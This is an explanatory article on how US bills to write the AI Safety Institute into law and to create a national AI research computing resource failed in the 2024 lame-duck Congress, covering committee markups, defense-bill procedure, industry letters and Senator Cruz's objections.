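# The failed attempt to pass US AI bills at the end of 2024

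## Background: how AI bills came to depend on year-end legislation

In November and December 2024, in the last weeks of the 118th United States Congress, lawmakers of both parties tried to pass several artificial intelligence (AI) bills by attaching them to larger legislation. Of the two that drew the most attention, one would have written into law the US AI Safety Institute, a small government unit that tested advanced AI models. The other, the CREATE AI Act, would have set up a permanent public source of computing power and data for researchers. Neither passed, although both had sponsors in both parties, committee approval in both chambers, and the backing of technology companies and AI safety groups.

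The lame-duck session runs from a November election until the new Congress starts in January. Outgoing members can still vote during it, and any bill still unfinished at the end lapses. With little time to debate measures one by one, members try to add their proposals to a must-pass bill, meaning one that Congress is almost certain to enact. The two must-pass bills at the end of 2024 were the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which is the yearly defense policy bill, and a bill to keep the government funded past 20 December.

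### The Senate working group and its roadmap

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The group said it was needed because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". The four senators arranged three briefings for their colleagues that summer, the last one classified, and then nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn, on subjects from copyright to national security. More than 150 people took part, including executives, union leaders, civil rights advocates and AI researchers.

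Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sundar Pichai all came to the opening forum in September 2023. Schumer said afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI (Fortune, 2024). Their answer did not commit them to supporting any particular bill.

The group published its conclusions, a 31-page "roadmap", on 15 May 2024. Headlines focused on its goal of spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research and development. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that had proposed in 2021 to double such federal spending every year for five years from a base of about $1 billion. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose 2024) reports that actual spending had reached only about $3 billion in fiscal year 2023. Congress had also capped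 its spending for the next two years, so the senators proposed emergency appropriations to fill the gap. They also recommended passing the CREATE AI Act and funding the AI Safety Institute. They cited the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate bill that would have established the institute in law, as a model for prize competitions.

The roadmap was not itself legislation. "It is the committees that do the legislating," Schumer told the Senate that day (Congressional Record, 2024), and he hoped they would get bills passed by the end of the year. He also decided to move individual bills as they became ready, rather than in one large AI package, so that the easy ones did not have to wait for the hard ones. House lawmakers wanted the same, according to Axios's report on the roadmap. The approach was sensible enough, but it meant that every bill needed its own route through two chambers in an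 election year, when floor time was already short.

The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but if one senator objects, ending debate usually takes 60 votes and can use up days of floor time. A majority leader can spare that time for only a few bills. The House must then pass the same text. Two other technology bills had already passed the Senate but stalled in the House by the autumn. The Defiance Act, which would let victims of deepfakes sue, had passed unanimously, and a children's online safety bill had passed by 91 votes to 3. Both were still waiting for a House vote in November, the safety bill because the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had doubts about its wording. The institute and research bills were further behind, with only committee approval in both chambers.

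By then Schumer had changed course. Mangas, Bass and Frelinghuysen (2024), in *Legislation Most Likely To Pass In Lame Duck Session*, reported that he was leading efforts in both parties and both chambers to assemble an AI package. All three work for the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and two are former Republican congressmen. Their list of candidates began with the research resource and the AI Safety Institute, followed by the Defiance Act and eight smaller bills on matters such as AI education, technical standards and government purchasing.

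### What the AI Safety Institute was in 2024

The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. Its staff evaluated the most advanced AI models and worked on standards and testing methods that companies could adopt voluntarily. It had no power to license or block a model.

Accounts of the institute's origin differ. In November 2024, Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* described its creation as an element of President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023 (White House, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Two days later, by the date in Akin's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the administration announced that the Commerce Department "will establish" the institute through NIST to support the department's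 new responsibilities under the order (Department of Commerce, 2023). NIST (2023) also called the institute part of its response to the order. The Commerce Department therefore set up the institute in response to the order. Roll Call's shorthand is understandable, since the department itself later wrote that the institute existed "at the direction of President Biden".

In January 2024 the four senators of the working group asked for $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, as Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported. The spending law that Biden signed in March included that sum, according to Ripon Advance. But a line in a yearly spending law does not oblige any later administration to keep an institute open or doing the same work.

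The 2024 election mattered so much to the institute's supporters because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, and a commerce secretary can reorganize what an earlier secretary created. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Later that month, he ordered his advisers to review every action agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). The institute was an obvious subject for that review because it had been set up to carry out duties under Biden's order.

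A statute would have given the institute some protection, because only Congress could then have abolished it or changed its legal duties. An administration could still have replaced the institute's leaders, left posts empty or asked for a smaller budget.

### How an unrelated measure gets into the defense bill

Members of Congress attach other bills to the NDAA because it reliably passes. The act for fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in 64 years. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought the NDAA might be "the last vestige of traditional legislating" (Thornberry 2021). Congress had already passed AI legislation this way, enacting the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a civilian research law, as one division of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021.

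The *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the ordinary procedure for the defense bill. The House and Senate Armed Services committees each draft a bill and amend it at a markup, the meeting at which a committee debates and votes on changes. In the House, a member whose amendment touches another committee's subject typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to have the bill referred there. Without these letters, the defense bill could go to one committee after another and be delayed for weeks. The Senate committee does most of its markup in closed session.

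A measure left out during committee markup can still be added on the floor. The House sometimes allows hundreds of amendments and adopts many of them in batches. In the Senate, floor debate usually depends on unanimous consent. In September 2024, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Jack Reed and Roger Wicker, gathered 93 senators' amendments into a single "manager's package". According to the committee's *Reed and Wicker File Manager's Package*, the committee's leaders from both parties, all the other committees with jurisdiction, and the Senate leadership had agreed to the contents. Much of the package had little to do with the armed forces, and it included whole authorization bills for the intelligence agencies and the State Department.

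The two chambers must then agree on one text. The traditional method is a conference committee, whose members come mainly from the two Armed Services committees but can include members of other committees for the parts that concern them. Congress did not use one for fiscal year 2025, as it had not for 2022 and 2023. The House had passed its version in June by 217 votes to 199, and the Senate committee had approved its own by 22 to 3. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025) reports that the leaders of the Armed Services committees then negotiated an agreement and inserted it into an unrelated bill that had already moved between the chambers. The full House and Senate vote on such an agreement as it stands, so in practice a measure that the negotiators leave out does not get into the defense bill.

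Negotiators add outside material at that stage "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it", according to Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee. The four corners are the chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the responsible committee in each chamber. Rogers described this custom in late 2025 while explaining why he opposed putting a ban on state AI laws into that year's defense bill, so he had an interest in stressing it. But the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reported that he held to it while Trump and the House Republican leaders were pressing for the ban. The Senate committee had also described much the same practice the year before.

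Senate Commerce and House Science were the committees responsible for the institute and the research resource. Their chairs and ranking members, the four corners, were Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz in the Senate and Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren in the House in 2024. A committee can report a bill by majority vote over its ranking member's objections, but by custom that member has something close to a veto over adding the bill to the defense bill. This largely explains why a bill with a committee's approval and sponsors in both parties could still be stuck. The agreement of about a dozen people, including the party leaders and the heads of the Armed Services committees, mattered more than a majority in either chamber.

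The AI bills also started outside the defense bill. Both versions of that bill had many AI provisions. Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024) lists them by section, including a security center for AI at the National Security Agency, a center for AI-enabled weapons, plans for the Pentagon's AI workforce, notification rules for American investment in Chinese technology, and AI lessons in schools run by the Defense Department. Nothing on Akin's list would have established the AI Safety Institute in law or created the research resource. Supporters of the AI bills had to persuade negotiators to add new provisions late in the process, which is harder than defending a provision that one chamber has already accepted.

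### Authorization, appropriation and the stopgap

Passing an AI bill as part of the defense bill would not have funded the programs it created. Congress normally sets up a body or program in an authorization, which may name a sum for it, and provides the money in a separate appropriation. The NDAA is an authorization, so it does not itself provide the $883.7 billion named in the 2025 act. Years can pass between the two steps. The working group's roadmap lists accounts from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 semiconductor and research law, that Congress had authorized but never fully funded. The AI Safety Institute, by contrast, had an appropriation but no authorization of its own.

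The other must-pass bill was the one to fund the government. Congress divides the spending it decides each year among 12 appropriations bills. By 11 November 2024, the House had passed five of them and the Senate none, and the two chambers' spending totals differed by roughly $90 billion, according to Mangas and colleagues. The government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies at existing funding levels. Congress had passed it in September, and it expired on 20 December.

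A continuing resolution is an ordinary law, so it can include any unrelated provisions that both chambers accept. The September resolution extended the national flood insurance program, the E-Verify system for checking workers' immigration status, several veterans' programs, a counter-drone program and the Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act. But these were existing laws and programs that needed more time. Leaders trying to pass a short bill before a shutdown have good reason to keep new institutions out of it, and funding at existing levels left no room for anything like $32 billion a year. A full set of appropriations bills would have suited the AI bills better, but Johnson opposed combining all 12 into one, and he could extend the stopgap into 2025 and leave the decisions to the next Congress.

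### The position on 12 November 2024

Congress returned on 12 November, a week after the election, with 24 legislative days left in the year by Axios's count. Republicans had won the Senate and were on course to hold the House, so from January they would run the committees and the floor in both chambers. The Democrats' main priority until then was to confirm as many of Biden's judges as possible, and 25 judicial nominations were waiting for the Senate floor. Since the spending bills might well slip into the new year, Axios judged that the defense bill was the only thing driving action on AI. A House Republican leadership aide said the two chambers were still negotiating which AI measures to include, and the bills that the House Science Committee had approved in September, including the CREATE AI Act, were leading contenders.

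Republicans had less reason to bargain than in October, because they could avoid making concessions to pass a bill in December by waiting until January. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Roll Call that lawmakers might pause on the institute in particular, because some Republicans thought its mandate was too broad.

In 2017 Congress did not finish that year's spending bills until May, which disrupted the first months of Trump's first term. Mangas and colleagues thought that Johnson might support a larger spending deal if Trump preferred to settle the budget before taking office. This was a strong argument for finishing the budget early, since it had a shutdown date, but the AI bills had no such deadline. Republicans who liked them could reintroduce them in the new Congress and write the terms themselves.

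## The bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law

By September 2024 each chamber had a bill to establish the institute in law. In the Senate, Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Young sponsored S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, on 9 September, and Lucas and Lofgren joined them as sponsors. Three of the four corners had therefore sponsored one of the bills. The fourth, Cruz, opposed the institute.

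### What the two texts would have done

Both bills placed the body inside NIST, relied on voluntary cooperation from companies, and gave it no new enforcement power. Under the House bill, it would have measured what AI systems can and cannot do, carried out the research behind testing standards, helped federal agencies manage AI risks, and studied how AI systems might endanger the economy or national security.

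The Senate bill described a narrower mission, helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, but listed the institute's tasks in more detail. Using public or volunteered information, the institute would have assessed AI systems, supported red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its flaws), published tools to counter tampering with training data, and developed ways to detect and label AI-generated content.

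The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared the bills in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). It complained that both bills addressed testing only indirectly. The Senate bill, for instance, referred to "supporting" red-teaming, while the group wanted the government to do this work itself because it thought companies were unlikely to have the same expertise. The complaint is fair about the AI Safety Institute's own duties, but another part of the Senate bill would have had NIST and the Energy Department develop and run tests in shared facilities called testbeds, giving priority to threats such as autonomous hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies could have volunteered their models for these tests.

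Each bill also required a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups, like the one the Commerce Department had announced in February 2024. The Senate bill would have required NIST's director to consult the consortium at least every quarter. The bills also differed on money, staff and how long the arrangements would last.

| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
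|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for opening | 90 days after enactment | None |
| Money for the body | No sum named | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Experts hired under special rules | Up to 30, until 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
| Expiry | None for the institute; seven years for the testbeds | Six years |
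| Information from companies | Exempt from public disclosure | No government body could use it to regulate the company that supplied it |

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, found that the House bill would authorize $10 million without affecting direct spending, according to LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Direct spending is money that doesn't need a yearly appropriation. An authorization provides no money, so the bill had no dedicated funding. It made the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would have had no duty to open it if Congress had provided nothing. The $10 million only matched what the institute had received for fiscal year 2024, and the bill named no sum for later years.

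The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) likewise found no direct spending in the Senate bill. The only sum it mentions is $500,000 to $1.25 million a year for three years to set up a nonprofit foundation for standards and measurement.

The House rule on company information was the most contentious difference between the bills. The Future of Life Institute called it "highly risky" because NIST could receive evidence of a serious danger that no federal or state regulator could use against the company. The argument for the rule is that sharing was voluntary, and companies would probably share less if what they disclosed could lead to penalties.

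### The markup of 31 July 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee pulled the bill from a markup in May, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), and took it up on 31 July along with 32 others. Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to occupy the committee for hours. Axios, citing an industry source, reported that he and Cantwell were negotiating which bills to consider and how to change them.

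One of the amendments Cruz filed would have replaced all of S. 4178 with a 10-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order, the White House's AI Bill of Rights and any similar documents. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The amendment targeted federal rules, unlike the ban on state AI laws that Trump sought in 2025. It had no cosponsors, and the bill the committee approved still established the institute.

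Cruz also forced roll calls on narrower amendments. One would have prohibited the government from requiring environmental impact assessments for AI development, and another would have repealed Biden's order. Forbes's video of the session shows that both failed by 12 votes to 14. All 12 votes in favor came from Republicans, including Young, Wicker and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who all sponsored the institute bill. Evidently a Republican could support the institute and still want to repeal the order that had led to it. DLA Piper adds that Cruz failed to remove the section on the institute or to bar the president from regulating AI without explicit permission from Congress.

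Cantwell told the committee that, apart from Cruz's amendment, the order was not in any of the legislation before it. She was nearly right, though her own text cited the order in a provision on sharing government datasets. That text would not have enacted the order's requirements.

The committee accepted a Cruz amendment on equity and bias. It would have required the president to forbid agencies from telling developers to design AI "in an equitable way" or to "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments", as quoted by Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. (A disparate impact assessment checks whether a system that looks neutral has worse results for, say, one race or sex.) The amendment would also have barred agencies from issuing AI guidance that describes the United States as fundamentally racist or sexist, MeriTalk reported.

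The committee did not debate this amendment when it came up. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, read out its number in a list of nine amendments as part of her motion to approve the bill. The committee then turned to the amendments Cruz wanted to debate, and eventually approved the bill by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

The Democrats probably accepted the amendment to get the bill out of committee. The August recess was days away, Cruz could have used up much of the session, and they could hope to drop the provision later in talks with the House. The Future of Life Institute feared that the amendment would keep agencies, including the AI Safety Institute, from doing valuable research. NIST had already listed the amplification of historical biases as a risk of generative AI. Under the directive, NIST might have been unable to recommend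 the obvious way to test for these biases.

A committee normally has to report a bill formally before the full Senate can take it up. Cantwell reported the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* only on 18 December, according to Congress's record of the bill, two days before government funding was due to run out. By then there was no realistic chance of a separate debate. The delay probably did less harm than it might seem, because the sponsors could have attached the text to another bill without a formal report.

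The House bill moved faster. The Science Committee approved it on 11 September, two days after its introduction. The committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers.

### The letters from companies and AI safety groups

Two coalition letters urged Congress to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organized the first, dated 29 July. It had more than 45 signatories, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir signed alongside AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that often criticizes large technology companies, also signed.

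Two days before the Senate markup, the signatories wrote to the chairs and ranking members of the House and Senate committees responsible for the bills. They made a mainly commercial case, arguing that businesses were holding back from using AI because they were unsure of the risks, and that a government body that brought experts together to write voluntary standards would make adoption less risky. They said this would help ordinary companies most, since few could develop their own tests.

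The second letter, of 21 October, had more than 60 signatories and went to the party leaders in both chambers. Anthropic, Google, Intel and Lockheed Martin were among the new names. SIIA (2024), a software industry association that also signed, published the letter. The coalition asked Congress to pass a bill before the end of the year and to provide the resources for it. The signatories now put more weight on national security and foreign competition, arguing that other countries were setting up their own institutes and that the United States would either lead that work or risk "letting other countries write the rules". They also wanted the institute to test models before their release, which was more than either bill clearly required.

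The coalition was unusually broad, but supporting the idea did not mean expecting it to pass. The Center for Data Innovation signed both letters, yet Castro, who worked at the think tank it was part of, doubted the institute's prospects by November.

### Cruz's objections and the replies

Cruz saw the companies' support as evidence against the bill. His main charge was regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In his opening statement at the markup, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerated the dangers of their products and then asked the government to save them from themselves. He said their companies placed former employees in government to write the rules, then applauded the new bureaucracy. He argued that this would protect large companies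 from competition.

The list of signatories fits part of this account, since nearly all the leading American AI developers wanted the institute. But the institute would have had no power to issue binding rules, so it is hard to see how it could have kept out their competitors. A small company could have ignored its guidelines, and several small companies signed the letters. Cantwell stressed at the markup that the bill placed no new requirements on companies. MeriTalk reported that Young also described its purpose as "voluntary standards and best practices".

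Cruz had better grounds for concern that voluntary standards could become the basis for binding ones. On the same day, also by voice vote, the committee approved a bill by Klobuchar and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the Klobuchar-Thune bill would have required developers of certain AI systems to comply with testing standards issued by the Commerce Department, with fines for some violations. The institute bill did not do this, but it would have given the government more expertise for writing such standards.

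The Future of Life Institute, which was on the opposite side from Cruz, warned that companies donating to the bill's proposed foundation might gain influence over the AI Safety Institute's research. It asked for strict limits on how the foundation could use their money.

Cruz also argued that the United States was starting to copy Europe. He said that the American and European economies had been about the same size when the internet took off, and that light regulation had since made the American one 50 percent larger. But he did not separate the effect of internet rules from the many other things that affect growth over three decades. Cantwell replied that the government had helped the internet grow by developing standards with industry. The Senate bill had little in common with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes legal duties on companies. It even ordered a study of federal rules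 that hold back AI innovation.

Cruz took this argument further on 21 November, nine days into the lame-duck session, in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He wrote that European governments were trying to regulate AI in the United States as well as in their own countries. He objected to the Biden administration's agreement with Britain to collaborate on testing AI models, and to an international AI treaty that the administration had signed without submitting it to the Senate. At the markup, he had already called up an amendment against international AI agreements that Congress had not approved.

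The letter's immediate target was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that was hosting a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a law requiring people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. As evidence, he pointed to its lobbying in Washington, its British leadership and its research collaborations with the British institute. He also noted that GovAI belonged to the American institute's consortium and that a draft NIST guideline cited it several times. He asked the Justice Department for documents by 12 December.

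GovAI answered that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). Cruz's letter shows that GovAI tried to influence American policy, which GovAI had partly described in its own annual report. But the letter cites no instructions or money from the British government, so the larger claim of foreign government influence has little support.

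Cruz's newest argument was about censorship. He wrote that people who spoke of AI "safety" often meant disinformation and bias, and that standards on these subjects would let officials decide what Americans could see and say. His example was European regulators' action against Elon Musk's social network X. The Senate bill included methods for detecting and labeling AI-generated content, but these were voluntary, and the institute would have had no power to remove content. The concern applies better to other NIST guidance, which listed misinformation as a risk for AI developers to reduce.

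Cruz's letter did not mention S. 4178, but its criticism applied directly to the bill, which would have made cooperation with foreign counterparts one of the institute's legal duties. The timing gave the letter more weight. Cruz made it public on 2 December, and FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* pointed out that he was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee.

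Finally, he argued that regulation would give China the lead in AI. Supporters saw the same rivalry as a reason to pass the bill, arguing that if the United States did not help write international standards, its adversaries would. They had also accepted restrictions on China. An amendment from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, excluded China from the bill's proposed alliances on standards until the US Trade Representative found that China was meeting its World Trade Organization commitments. The text reported in Congress also barred entities controlled by certain foreign governments from using the institute's resources. The Future of Life Institute thought the restrictions went too far and might prevent useful exchanges on safety.

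Young overstated his case when he claimed that nobody had made a substantive objection to the bill. Cruz objected to the government's having such an institute and tried to delete it from the bill, and whether AI needs its own federal standards body is a substantive question. Young had a better point about the wording. Cruz warned of compulsory environmental audits and of an institute "run by White House political officials", but the bill required no such audits and put the institute under the director of NIST. Cruz wanted Congress to pass narrow laws against specific harms, and offered as a model his own Take It Down Act, which makes websites remove sexual images published without the subject's consent. His position was coherent, and redrafting the institute's duties would not have fully satisfied him.

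### The institute after 2024

Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The institute survived the repeal of Biden's order. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported. S. 4178 would have written the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" into law, so Lutnick would have needed Congress to change it. The House bill had left "safety" out of the center's name but kept it among its purposes.

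Young and Cantwell introduced a new version of their bill, S. 3952, on 26 February 2026. It would authorize CAISI to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). The bill's purpose had changed little since 2024, but it now used the administration's name for the institute.

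In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to 0, sending it to the full House. Members added standards for AI agents, research on how models reach their outputs, and a requirement that CAISI track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. Obernolte proposed but withdrew two amendments, one to raise CAISI's authorization to $100 million, ten times the figure in his 2024 bill, and one to let it hire as many technical experts as its work required.

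## The CREATE AI Act and the public research computing resource

The CREATE AI Act would have set up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared public supply of computing power and large datasets for universities and others without their own. Its sponsors wrote in the bill's findings that AI research depends on these resources, and that often only very large technology companies have access to them.

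Heinrich introduced S. 2714, the *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, in July 2023 with Young, Rounds and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. Three of the four belonged to Schumer's working group. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, led an identical House bill, H.R. 5077. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023) lists 57 Democratic and 12 Republican sponsors for the House bill.

### The pilot already running

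The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 authorized a task force on a public research computing resource, and in January 2023 the task force recommended building it. Biden's order then directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, to start a pilot.

The pilot opened in January 2024. NSF planned to run it for two years and give researchers computing power, data, software and training (Axios, 2024). It was vulnerable because it was temporary and, like the AI Safety Institute, rested on an order that Trump had promised to repeal.

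Still, Republicans had less reason to see NAIRR as Biden's project. In an interview that the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI published during the lame-duck session, its executive director, Russell Wald, recalled "signals of support" for such a resource from technology officials late in Trump's first term.

### What the bill would have created

The bill would have given NSF's director a year to set up NAIRR, which would have had no expiry date. A new office inside NSF would have overseen NAIRR and held an open competition to choose its operator, either a nongovernmental organization or a group of partners. The office would have reviewed the operator's performance every year and replaced the operator if it was unsatisfactory.

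NAIRR would have offered on-site and commercial cloud computing, software, datasets and training. Users could also have sent requests to AI models through a programming interface, without holding copies of the models. The bill included access to testbeds for measuring and comparing AI systems. This overlapped a little with the institute's work, but outside researchers would have done the testing.

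The bill would have let researchers, teachers and students in the United States apply to use the resource if they belonged to an American university, nonprofit, government agency or federally funded research center. It excluded people working for certain foreign governments. Small businesses would have qualified only if a federal agency had already funded them, for example through a small-business research grant. A startup with only private investors would not have qualified unless NSF and the White House science office added a category for it, although Stanford HAI described the resource as serving startups as well as academics.

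The Senate Commerce Committee changed the bill considerably in July 2024, working from a substitute text by Young. In the 2023 version, a subcommittee of federal agencies, chaired by the director of the White House science office, would have approved the operating plan and requested the budget. The committee's version gave responsibility for the plan and the budget to the office at NSF. It also dropped a rule reserving a "significant percentage" of the computing time for projects mainly about subjects such as safety, privacy, ethics and civil rights. Those projects would have had priority when demand exceeded supply.

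The operator would still have reviewed applications for ethical and safety problems, but researchers working on AI safety lost their guaranteed share. The changes reduced the White House's role and removed a preference for civil rights work, which probably made the bill easier for Republicans to accept.

Neither version specified a sum, and both made what NAIRR offered "subject to the availability of appropriations". The operator would have had to provide a free tier, with its size depending on how much Congress appropriated, and could have charged users at cost for anything beyond it. The committee's version would have let NSF keep these fees and spend them without a further appropriation. But fees probably could not have paid for the whole resource, because its main users would have been people who could not afford commercial prices.

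A Congressional Budget Office table of House Science Committee bills, published in December 2024, covers six of the nine AI bills that the committee had approved in September, but not the CREATE AI Act. Members could support the resource without committing to any amount, but the bill set no limit to reassure those who worried about its cost.

The bill would have given NAIRR a legal basis, a dedicated office and a single operator, which the pilot lacked. It did not guarantee NAIRR even as much computing power as the pilot had.

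### Two committees, two kinds of vote

The Senate Commerce Committee pulled the CREATE AI Act from its May 2024 markup along with the institute bill, according to DLA Piper. On 31 July it approved the CREATE AI Act by 19 votes to 7. This was the only bill on the committee's list of actions that day to receive final approval by roll call. The committee approved the institute bill, which Cruz had fought much harder in public, by voice vote.

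The committee's list does not name the seven opponents. They were probably Republicans, because Republicans were the ones who objected to a larger government role in AI. But Democrats and their allies had only 14 votes on the committee, so at least five Republicans must have voted for the bill.

The Senate Commerce Committee's account also doesn't include any opponent's reason for voting against this bill. Cruz's opening statement, which the committee also published, did not mention the bill, but one passage applied to it more than to the institute. He said that private individuals had built AI without the government, and he mocked the idea that it "can only be successful now with the government's help". He also wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted", and an open-ended computing program for researchers in every field did not meet either condition.

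H.R. 5077 met no visible opposition in the House. The Science Committee amended it and approved it by voice vote on 11 September. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript of the session. Lucas, the Republican chairman, told members that the nine bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", and that authorizing NAIRR would allow valuable research to continue. Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said the two parties had agreed on every bill and amendment beforehand.

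The voice vote therefore reflected a negotiated agreement, and the bill entered the lame-duck session with the support of both House committee leaders. In November, Axios listed it among the leading candidates for inclusion in the defense bill. According to GovInfo, the government's publishing service, Cantwell did not formally report S. 2714 to the Senate until 17 December, and did so without a written report. She reported the institute bill the next day, which left little time to debate either bill separately.

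### The case for the resource

Wald mainly argued that industry dominated AI research. He thought giving universities and nonprofits access to the resource would produce work "that is not profit-motivated" and bring more people into decisions about how to use AI responsibly. He also expected benefits in medicine, robotics and energy, and warned that China was advancing in some of the same fields. On 18 November, 78 academic, industry and civil society leaders signed an open letter urging Congress to pass the bill.

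Stanford had an interest in the outcome, since its own researchers would have been eligible to use NAIRR, but that does not make the argument wrong. A company has little reason to pay for research that makes its products look worse or has no commercial use, and a university group without enough computing power cannot easily do such research on large models.

The sponsors made a similar case with figures. A fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich's office put NSF's funding for AI research at $700 million in fiscal year 2023, far less than the private sector had been spending. Funded from budgets of that size, NAIRR could have supported many smaller studies and tests of existing models, but it could not have closed the gap or let universities train models to rival those of the largest companies.

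This may help explain why the largest companies supported the bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google, IBM and the Information Technology Industry Council among the endorsers. Some of them also stood to gain business, because the bill required NAIRR to include commercial cloud providers and access to AI models. Google and IBM sell cloud computing, and OpenAI sells access to its models. Part of any appropriation could therefore have gone to the companies whose dominance the sponsors complained about.

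The fifth endorser was the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety legislation. In *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), it praised the Senate committee for approving the CREATE AI Act together with the institute bill and two others. The CREATE AI Act listed the testing and evaluation of AI systems among NAIRR's purposes, and independent researchers need computing power for that work. This gave a safety group a reason to support the bill, even though it might have worried about spreading computing power more widely.

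### A subsidy and a testing body compared

The research resource (NAIRR) and the testing institute met different kinds of resistance. Cruz objected to the institute mostly because of the standards it would write, and NAIRR would not have written any. A senator who disliked regulation could still have supported NAIRR as an investment in American research.

Cruz's charge of regulatory capture gave him a reason to favor the bill, because NAIRR would have given universities and some small firms access to equipment that the largest AI companies already had. But he could have objected that the government would be paying cloud providers to supply it, and he had complained in the same statement about money going to consultants and contractors.

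Cost was an objection to the resource but hardly to the institute. To be useful, a national computing service would need far more than the institute's $10 million every year, since chips age quickly and demand grows. The voting record fits this difference. Seven senators opposed the subsidy on a roll call, while no senator insisted on one for final approval of the institute.

However, the votes are weak evidence of how strongly members felt. A voice vote doesn't record who opposed a bill, and Cruz had tried to delete the institute from its own bill. Judging by what opponents said and did, as well as the tally, the research resource was less controversial than the institute. Wald agreed, calling it "low-hanging fruit", and was optimistic about its chances despite the crowded calendar.

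### New versions in 2025 and 2026

Wald had warned that failure would send the bill "back to the drawing board", because some of its champions were leaving Congress. Eshoo was one of them. Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 2385, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025*, on 26 March 2025.

Their text kept most of the 2023 structure, including the White House-led subcommittee and the priority for safety and privacy projects. It dropped the references to groups underrepresented in science and no longer listed "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI as a purpose. It also allowed NAIRR to accept cash, services and property from private donors. This answered part of the objection about cost, but it would have made NAIRR partly dependent on gifts from industry, even though the resource was intended to reduce researchers' reliance on industry.

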